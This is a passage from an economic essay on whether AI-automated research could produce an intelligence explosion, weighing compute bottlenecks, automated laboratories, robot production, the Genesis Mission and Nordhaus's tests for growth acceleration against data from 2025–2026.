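Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that companies do research as cheaply as they can. If chips get cheaper while wages rise, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy many more chips per employee, whereas a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the ratio much the same.

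When Whitfill and Wu counted all the compute available for research, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought so much more of it per employee that the two looked like easy substitutes. On this estimate, hardware is not a bottleneck, and an intelligence explosion could happen on the chips a company already has.

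They then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the models, since a test that was informative on a small model in 2019 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. They therefore measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its newest model. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't substitute for it. On this estimate, extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

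The data are too weak to decide between the two answers. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio one news report gave for OpenAI's spending in 2024. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, because it would shift every observation equally, but both elasticities could be wrong if the ratio changed over the decade. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the elasticity based on near-full-size experiments could be "badly wrong", because they in effect assumed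 that the number of such experiments never changed.

The estimate that favours an explosion is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, but under their own theory an elasticity of 0.89 rules out singular growth on fixed chips unless ideas get easier to find. The near-zero estimate stayed near or below zero in every check, though every check depends on the assumed ratio.

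The main disagreement is about how much people can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute of one full-size experiment. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because the number of useful experiments still can't grow. But if AI researchers kept getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will behave, they would need less and less compute for each discovery. Chan and colleagues think such improvements are plausible, since developers already extrapolate from very small models. They also accept that some methods may work only at a large scale, and they call for more data.

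### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, criticises the standard model for a different reason. It treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI program could replace a very good one.

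His own model divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion on fixed chips requires both to improve fast enough:

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

When the general level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli assumes σ is below 1, so a task left undone delays the rest.

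If efficiency alone improved, AI would finish its own tasks faster, but the research would still be held up by the tasks people do. With gains only in capability, AI could do more kinds of work, but the company would have to divide the same chips among them. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers.

To see whether recent progress meets the conditions, Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. Efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year and the staff of leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4, which gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. For capability he uses measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50 percent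 chance of completing. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that until then only people could do. These figures give a return on capability of 3.45, well above 1.

Both numbers are imprecise. Tadepalli varied all his inputs within plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The 60 percent figure depends on how work divides into short and long tasks, and he had to infer that division from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of cases.

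Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, as he acknowledges, so it can't show that this bottleneck is harmless. One of his alternative inputs counts that compute as part of the research effort, which then has grown by a factor of about 3.2 a year instead of 2.4. Following his method, dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of this larger figure lowers the return from 1.07 to 0.8. Some of the progress that seemed to come from hiring researchers would then have come from buying chips, and adding researchers alone would not sustain it.

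The efficiency gains may depend on hardware. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, which leaves a scale-independent gain of about 2.6 times, or 9 percent a year. If future algorithms follow the same pattern, a company with a fixed stock of chips would miss most of the gains. Tadepalli gives the 9 percent estimate a weight of one sixth, alongside three others that put efficiency growth at between 2.5 and 3.2 times a year. The choice of weights matters because uncertainty about efficiency contributes more to the uncertainty in his result than all the other inputs together.

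### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Companies publish more figures on how much of their work is automated than on how much automation affects the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic says the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August.

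For the second figure, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. This is much better than counting lines of code, since a line can be trivial. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Tadepalli notes that it has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or use them to test a theory.

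Automating 26 percent of the work would also speed it up less than the figure may suggest. If AI did that share instantly and people spent all their time on the other 74 percent, they would finish 1.35 times as fast. At 50 percent they would be twice as fast, and at 90 percent ten times. Most of the speed-up comes when automation is nearly complete, so a rapid rise from 1 to 26 percent matters mainly as a sign of where the trend may lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the remaining human work, reviewing code, is already the constraint at Anthropic because Claude produces code faster than people can check it.

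OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. A system that needs this much supervision adds to the research workforce, but the work is still limited by human time.

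Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had made staff about four times as productive, but said that doubling the pace of overall progress in this way would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. Its author guesses that overall progress would double if people could do their research work five times as fast, and thinks that a fortyfold acceleration would far more than double it.

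This dispute stems from a disagreement about how well research labour can substitute for chips. In the equal-weights example with an elasticity of 0.5, 40 times the labour roughly doubles the pace of progress, and even unlimited labour could do no more than double it. With an elasticity of about 0.75, five times the labour doubles the pace, and the limit is eight times the original pace. The comparison is rough, because overall progress also includes gains from larger training runs, but it suggests why people who agree on how useful the models are can disagree about whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

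Outside observers are cautious. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. He suggests watching the price of compute. If algorithms improve much faster than the chip supply grows, each chip can do more valuable work and companies will pay more for it. The price is a useful test because laboratories can't choose whether to publish it, although it could also rise simply because more people want to use AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research, and nearly all of it comes from what companies decide to release.

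### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research, whatever the reason, in an attempt to avoid the question of how labour and compute combine. They call growth self-sustaining if it accelerates without more people or chips. For that to happen, the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research, the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent, and the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient.

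They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tentatively estimate that each additional point must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents (AI programs that can write and test code on their own), each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent. Compounded over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times for a 15 percent gain.

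By this measure, the feedback loop exists but is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as rough, and it uses engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. They also see evidence that the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues write that current systems fall short and that newer ones are probably getting close, but they cite the same paper for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

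Growth that crossed the threshold could later fall below it. AI may greatly improve some algorithms but not others. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half the compute. Even if AI made one of them infinitely efficient, the whole run would still need half as much compute as before. Some improvements are also limited by the hardware. A program that runs at half of a chip's potential speed can at most become twice as fast, which is a reason to expect gains like AlphaEvolve's to run out on a given chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the easiest improvements are gone.

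More chips could prolong a spurt in AI progress, and revenue from better models already helps to pay for them. In Cunningham and colleagues' full model, this commercial feedback loop adds to the one in which AI improves algorithms, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Hardware would then help cause the explosion as well as limit it, though the commercial loop would move only as fast as companies could buy and install chips.

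In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects the trend towards automation to lead to a model that can develop its own successor, "given enough compute". According to The Decoder, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress in the paper's most extreme scenario. If so, automating the researchers would make the supply of chips more important than it is today.

An acceleration in AI research could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues show that the abilities that improve algorithms can accelerate without those that matter to the wider economy. AI can learn quickly to improve its own code because a computer can test each change within minutes or hours. In biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, tests are slower, noisier and more expensive, and many have to take place in a laboratory.

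## Robots and automated laboratories joined to supercomputers

Robots could take over some laboratory work. In an automated laboratory, a program chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the program uses the result to choose the next one. Governments and companies are now connecting such laboratories to supercomputers and AI models. Some writers also expect robots to build more robots, as well as the chip factories and power stations that AI needs. If they did, an intelligence explosion would no longer depend on a fixed stock of chips.

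### The Genesis Mission

The US government's Genesis Mission is one of the most ambitious plans of this kind. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Department of Energy leads the mission because it runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the department to build a single platform with six parts: supercomputers and cloud computing, AI agents that plan and automate research, software for simulation and design, AI models for particular sciences, government and private datasets, and experimental and manufacturing equipment that AI can direct. The order mentions quantum technology only as a field of research. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Darío Gil, who directs the mission,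 now describes quantum computing as one of its "three legs", along with supercomputing and AI.

The Department of Energy (2025) announced a goal on the same day as the order, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order itself sets no target for research productivity. Gil applies the department's goal to the roughly $1 trillion that the US spends on research and development each year.

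Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year. Even if the mission achieved this every decade, growth would only be exponential, with a long doubling time. The target is still demanding. Bloom and his colleagues, who measured the research effort behind Moore's law, also estimated that American research productivity as a whole had been halving about every 13 years. If that decline would otherwise continue, doubling productivity by 2035 would mean raising it to 3.4 times what it would have been without the mission.

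It will be hard to tell whether the department meets its target. The number of papers or patents can double without any more discoveries being made, especially now that AI makes papers so easy to write. According to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026), the department launched a "metascience" initiative (research on how research works) in October 2026 to advance the goal. A credible measure of productivity would be the most useful result of the initiative.

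### Money and first results

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, largely in computing and access to AI models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The two sums together are less than 1 percent of what the US spends on research and development in a year. The mission could still meet its target, because cheap tools can make expensive work more productive, but researchers far outside the funded projects would have to adopt them.

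Some of the scientists involved have lost other federal money. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) describes Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist who learned in January that the government was ending a programme whose grant he wanted to renew. He later won Genesis funding to design genomes with AI. The administration has cancelled or frozen thousands of other grants. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the mission does partly replace other research, counting only its own discoveries will overstate what it adds to science.

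Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in 2027. A Senate draft would provide at most about $468 million for Genesis work. Gil told FedScoop that funding limits what the mission can achieve.

The executive order gave the department until 21 August 2026 to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform. The department presented one a month early, at a summit in Washington. The demonstration was a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, and FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes several delays before it played. Researchers sign in once and can then use AI models, simulation agents and the laboratories' datasets without waiting for their institution to buy access. This should save them a good deal of time, but it does more to simplify access to research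 tools than to automate discovery.

The department received more than 5,000 proposals and had chosen 297 projects by October. Most of their grants last only nine months and began after the July announcement, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, so few projects could have produced much by the end of the year. FedScoop's review of the first year describes awards, new partners and hundreds of datasets that AI can now use, but no measured gain in research productivity, though one year is too short for a fair test.

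Some of the projects concern computers themselves. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists one at Harvard on error correction for quantum computers and one at Fermilab that will use AI to design chips quickly. ("Super Intelligence" is the department's new name for AI and is unrelated to Bostrom's definition.) The Fermilab chips are for space, strong radiation and extreme cold, so they won't make the next AI model cheaper to train.

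Robotic laboratories are a small part of the plan so far. The National Science Foundation is putting more than $400 million into 20 test beds, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). These are "programmable cloud laboratories", automated laboratories linked in a network, and Penn State is getting $20 million over four years to lead one of the teams. The Department of Energy plans to spend another $30 million on four robotics projects, but The Vanguard USA's *DOE taps 4 national labs for $30M robotics testbeds* reports that only $2 million of this comes from the 2026 budget. One of the four, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, will catalogue how laboratory robots fail and check whether an experiment met its scientific requirements, not just whether the robot completed its movements. A dispute over an earlier robotic laboratory shows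 why this work is useful.

### Two automated laboratories

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. For each target compound, a program trained on published recipes proposes up to five ways to make it. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and put it into an X-ray machine. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the pattern expected from the target. If the target makes up less than half of the product, another program uses the result to choose a new recipe.

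In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had run for 17 days, tried 355 recipes and made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as novel. The initial recipes produced 35 of the 41, and the loop that adjusted recipes after failed attempts produced only six.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and several other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, about two thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which different kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The A-Lab's targets had the same atoms in an orderly arrangement. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the software had not allowed for the random one.

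Ceder replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the claim that the A-Lab had made most of its targets. The critics seem to have the stronger case on whether the materials were new, which was the claim that attracted attention. Nobody disputes that the robots prepared and tested hundreds of samples in under three weeks. But an automated laboratory learns from its own analysis, so an error there can misdirect every later experiment, and people may not notice if results arrive faster than they can check them.

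In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a trial in which GPT-5 directed experiments in Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The goal was to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein without living cells. The laboratory makes the protein by adding DNA to a liquid that contains the protein-making machinery of cells, salts, sugars and other chemicals. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared them and measured how much protein each one made, and GPT-5 used the measurements to plan the next round.

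Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The cost per gram of protein fell 40 percent, from the previous best of $698 to $422. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the laboratory's procedures, and the trial covered only one protein.

This result is easier to trust than the A-Lab's because the protein was already known and the robots only had to measure its quantity. It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5's judgement and how much from the robots' ability to test so many mixtures. OpenAI reported that once the model could search the web and read relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to beat the earlier result. Each round took almost three weeks on average, although a language model can plan a round of experiments in minutes or hours.

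### Why experiments limit the gain

Laboratory work limits how much AI can speed up research, just as the work still done by humans limits the speedup when AI research is only partly automated. If a two-year project is half thinking and half laboratory work, it still takes a year when AI does all the thinking instantly.

| Share of the project spent in the laboratory | Speed if AI removes all thinking time | Speed if the laboratory work is also three times as fast |
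|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 30 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 3.3 times |

Robots can work at night and make fewer mistakes, but they mainly help by running more experiments at once. The A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day. Ten such laboratories could test about 210, but a powder that needs hours in the furnace would still need those hours in each one. Running experiments side by side doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. If a chemist needs to run ten such experiments and each takes a week, the work takes ten weeks, however many robots there are.

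The best reply is that a more intelligent researcher would need fewer experiments. With perfect foresight, the A-Lab could have made its 41 compounds with 41 recipes, about a ninth of the number it tried. If AI eliminated all the time spent thinking in the two-year project and nine tenths of the experiments, the project would run 20 times as fast. The limit on speed therefore depends on how much AI can learn from what scientists already know.

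Computers can speed up research more in some fields than in others. In chemistry, simulations can rule out many candidates before anyone makes them in a lab. In medicine, nobody yet understands the body well enough to predict from theory what a new drug will do, and a trial of whether it prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years. Chip research lies in between, since engineers understand the physics well but still have to test each new manufacturing process.

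### Partial and full automation

If robots could also build laboratories, chip factories and power stations, AI could get more hardware without waiting for human workers. In Ord's version of Jones's equation, the amount of hardware, C, would then rise with A, and growth could be singular even if ideas got harder to find.

The economist Jakub Growiec's hardware-software model helps to explain what would change. In this model, hardware means anything that performs physical actions, including human muscles, machines and computer chips. Software means the instructions, whether in a program or in someone's head. Machines can replace muscles, and programs can replace human thought. But hardware and software can't replace each other well, because a robot needs instructions to act, and a plan has no effect unless someone or something carries it out.

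When machines took over physical work during the industrial revolution, people still had to supply most of the instructions. Human thought therefore became the scarce input, and it grows only slowly, through population and education. If AI could supply all the instructions, copying them would cost almost nothing. Hardware would then be the scarce input, and an automated economy could build more of it.

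Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, state the result in terms of the elasticity of substitution between machines and human labour. If the elasticity is 1 or less, adding machines can't sustain growth unless technology also keeps making workers more productive. If it is far enough above 1, adding machines is enough to sustain growth. The elasticity is low while people remain essential for some tasks, because machines then complement them. Once machines can do every essential task, they become substitutes for people.

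A simple example with an elasticity of 0.5 shows the difference. Let K be the number of machines and h the share of the work that only people can do. Both K and output, Y, start at 1, and the number of people stays the same:

Y = 1 / ((1 − h)/K + h)

| Machines | Output if people do 10% of the work | Output if people do 1% | Output if people do none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
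| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99 | 10,000 |

If people must still do a tenth of the work, output can rise at most tenfold. That limit disappears when machines do everything, and the economy can keep growing by using machines to make more machines. The difference matters less in practice than in theory, because an economy in which people still did 1 percent of the work could grow a hundredfold, which would be enough to transform the world.

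Companies may also keep people involved in work that machines could do alone, because the law requires it or customers prefer it. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to make this less common, since firms that wait for slow human decisions would lose to faster rivals. This is plausible for software and trade, but less so for power stations, where a regulator can forbid construction until a person has approved the plans.

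Growiec and Prettner expect that under full automation the economy would grow at most as fast as compute accumulates, a rate they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. At that rate, output would double every 2.6 to 3.8 years, compared with more than 20 years for the world economy today. They call this a technological singularity because the economy would no longer need human input, but they rule out infinite output as physically impossible.

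Their estimate depends on energy and other resources not holding growth back. They acknowledge this and argue that enough investment can get around some of the constraints. But steel, copper and concrete have not become cheaper the way calculations have under Moore's law. An economy that produced 25 percent more compute each year would not automatically have 25 percent more power stations, or even enough electricity for its new chips.

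### The industrial explosion

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought estimated more directly how fast robots could multiply. They define an "industrial explosion" as growth in which AI and robots build more of the physical economy, including more robots, and they divide it into stages.

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Rough estimate of growth |
|---|---|---|
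| AI directs human workers | People, following detailed instructions | Output rises about tenfold within a few years |
| Robots replace the workers | Robots, in fully automated factories | The number of robots doubles about once a year at first |
| Manufacturing at the scale of molecules | Tiny machines, perhaps similar to living cells | Doublings take days or weeks |

The last stage relies on a comparison with biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers within days, so physics allows complicated machines to copy themselves that fast. But nobody knows how to build a similar machine that also does useful industrial work, and it would have to make computer chips, which flies do not.

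The estimate of one year looks optimistic for present technology, but not absurd. In a rich country, buildings, machines and other capital are worth about three times what the economy produces in a year. Even if people consumed nothing, reinvested everything and no equipment wore out, this stock would take about two years to double. To double it in one year, the same equipment would have to produce twice as much. That might be possible, since factories could run all night and robots wouldn't need houses, which make up a large part of a country's capital.

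If the number of robots doubles every year, it grows about a millionfold in twenty years. If it doubles every week, it grows that much in twenty weeks, but growth with a fixed doubling time is still only exponential. Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shorten as manufacturers learn from experience, but robots, like chips, have a minimum generation time, so growth still could not become singular.

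Energy would also limit the growth, though only after it had transformed the world. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries nearly 9,000 times as much. If the robots doubled energy use every year, they would need all of that sunlight after about 13 years. Output could keep growing for longer if machines became more efficient or moved into space.

The more immediate difficulty is that everything the robots need has to multiply with them. Their chips come from factories that take years to build, as TSMC found in Arizona. If a new chip factory takes three years to build, robot production can double every year only if each generation of factories has eight times the capacity of the one before. Mines, power lines and reactors can take even longer. Robots could speed up construction, but they would do less to shorten permitting, land disputes or the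 years it takes to find out whether a mine is worth opening.

### Robots in 2026

Since 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has run factories in which robots assemble other robots, sometimes for weeks without any staff present. But people still design the robots, repair the machinery and supply the parts, so these factories automate only a small part of the work needed to make robots.

According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories worldwide had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, 9 percent more than the year before. At that rate the number doubles every eight years. Most are mechanical arms that repeat a programmed movement in a fixed place, and they work well because engineers have arranged the factory around them.

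Humanoid robots are meant to do varied work in places built for people. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025, most of them Chinese. Figure AI, an American start-up, said that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina during an eleven-month trial. This was a single repetitive task of the kind that ordinary robots already do. In January 2026 Musk said that Tesla's Optimus robots were not yet doing much useful work in its factories. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to use humanoids at its factory in Georgia from 2028, at first to sort parts.

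If humanoid production doubled every year from 13,000, it would reach a billion a year after about 16 years. Carmakers could reach that rate much sooner by converting their factories, since the world makes around 90 million cars and other vehicles a year and an average car weighs as much as about twenty humanoids. Production could start very fast with the material and factory space available, so the main obstacle is that the robots can't yet do most jobs.

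Language models learned from the enormous amount of text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel and do when they thread a cable or free a jammed part. Developers train robots in simulations and by recording people who steer them remotely. AI has made robots much better at unfamiliar tasks, but factories also need reliability. If a robot performs a task every minute and succeeds 99 times in 100, someone has to step in about every 100 minutes. Finding and fixing such rare failures takes many hours with real machines, and faster AI research alone can do little to shorten that time.

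## Nordhaus's tests for acceleration in the economy

If computers and robots were about to make economic growth explode, ordinary statistics should already show signs of it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out what those signs would be and looked for them in American data. He defined the singularity as the point where the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year. The US economy has usually grown by 2 or 3 percent a year.

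### When cheap computing speeds up growth

Nordhaus begins by pointing out that "the economy does not run on bits alone". People also need food and houses, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials. If computing can't replace these, cheaper computing eventually stops helping the economy grow.

Growth in total consumption is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by the share of spending that goes to it. The effect of cheaper computing therefore depends on what happens to its share as the price falls. This depends in turn on the elasticity of substitution, here between the different things that people buy. If computing's productivity grows at a rate h₁, the other good's at h₂, and the elasticity is σ, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on the other good grows at a rate of

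(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

When σ is above 1, people buy so much more computing that they spend a larger share of their income on it, even though each calculation costs less. When σ is below 1, the share shrinks.

Suppose people buy only computing and haircuts. Computing improves by 50 percent a year, haircuts never improve, and people start by spending 10 percent of their income on computing.

| Years elapsed | Share spent on computing, σ = 0.5 | Growth in consumption, σ = 0.5 | Share spent on computing, σ = 2 | Growth in consumption, σ = 2 |
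|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.1% | 10% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 1.6% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 87% | 42% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 50% |

After twenty years, a calculation costs about 3,300 times less relative to a haircut in both cases. With an elasticity of 0.5, people by then spend nearly all their money on haircuts, so cheaper computing adds little and growth falls towards zero. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. With an elasticity of 1, computing's share of spending stays at 10 percent and growth at 4.1 percent. Even with an elasticity of 2, growth can't exceed 50 percent a year, the rate at which computing improves.

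Growth can rise without limit only if computers also help to produce more computers. In Nordhaus's second model, labour and "information capital" (computers and software) together produce everything, and people invest a fixed share of output, s, in more capital, K. If capital can't easily replace labour, the fixed supply of workers sets the pace and output per person stops growing. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, and the growth rate of output, Y, approaches

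h + sY/K

Here h is the yearly improvement in capital. Better machines produce more per unit of capital, so Y/K grows at rate h, and growth keeps speeding up. If h is 10 percent and sY/K starts at 5 percent, the economy grows by 15 percent a year at first, 20 percent after seven years and 30 percent after fourteen.

Nordhaus simulated the path from an ordinary economy to this state, assuming a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were rising by 200 percent a year, although workers' share of income was approaching zero.

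The growth rate in this model rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's forecast, but stays finite at every date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Nordhaus doesn't distinguish this from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in his model even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The model therefore leaves out Good's loop. Adding it could make the explosion happen sooner, but computing would still need to replace other inputs.

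### The seven tests

Nordhaus derived one test from the first model and six from the second.

| Question | Result for the US | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Do people spend a rising share on goods that get cheaper? | No. From 1929 to 2012, goods whose prices rose tended to gain share. | – |
| Is productivity growth speeding up? | No. It was slightly slower after 1990 than before. | – |
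| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. | About 100 years |
| Are capital goods getting cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate? | No. The yearly fall was 1.4% in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012. | – |
| Is capital growing much faster than output? | No. It grew more slowly than output in all three periods. | – |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, but slowly. | Over 100 years |
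| Is wage growth speeding up? | No. It was 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013. | – |

The first test covered up to 89 kinds of consumer spending. Shifts in spending had reduced the growth of consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Between 1990 and 2013 the pattern reversed and goods that became cheaper gained share, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

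Nordhaus measured productivity growth as the growth in output that extra labour and capital can't explain. It averaged 1.3 percent a year between 1949 and 2014.

Both estimates of the time remaining depend on Nordhaus's simulation, in which growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. He extended the trend since 2000 in a straight line and found that capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. He then applied the same threshold to information capital's share of all capital. Information equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012. At that rate of growth, their share would reach 80 percent in about 140 years. The share of information equipment alone fell from 4.5 percent in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012, despite the internet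 boom in between.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics miss much of the productivity growth that comes from Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77 percent of information technology in 2002, and any gains from it would appear in the measured productivity of their industries. Consumers' purchases were about 2.5 percent of the economy. If statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, he wrote, they would understate the national figure by only 0.025 points. This is an arithmetic error, and the correct figure is 0.25 points, which is large relative to average productivity growth of 1.3 percent. Adding it would still not bring growth close to an explosion. The two tests based on shares also don't depend on measuring prices correctly.

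### What the data showed in 2025 and 2026

American productivity growth has recovered, but only to its long-run average. Output per hour worked grew by 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2019 to mid-2026, the same rate as its average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth has slowed more recently, from 3.2 percent in 2024 to 2.3 percent in 2025, according to the bureau's revised figures as reported in Polish by Parkiet (*W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*). It was 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

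That last number will probably rise a little. *US-Wirtschaft überrascht* reports that after the bureau published it, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. This was the fastest growth in three years, but only about a fifth of Nordhaus's threshold. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). If he is right, even the recovery is weak evidence for acceleration.

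Capital's share of income has moved much more clearly in the direction of a singularity. Workers received 53.0 percent of what businesses outside farming produced in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, apart from small later revisions. The share a year earlier was 53.8 percent, according to Fortune. In the whole economy, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of income, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 when workers receive less than half (Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026)).

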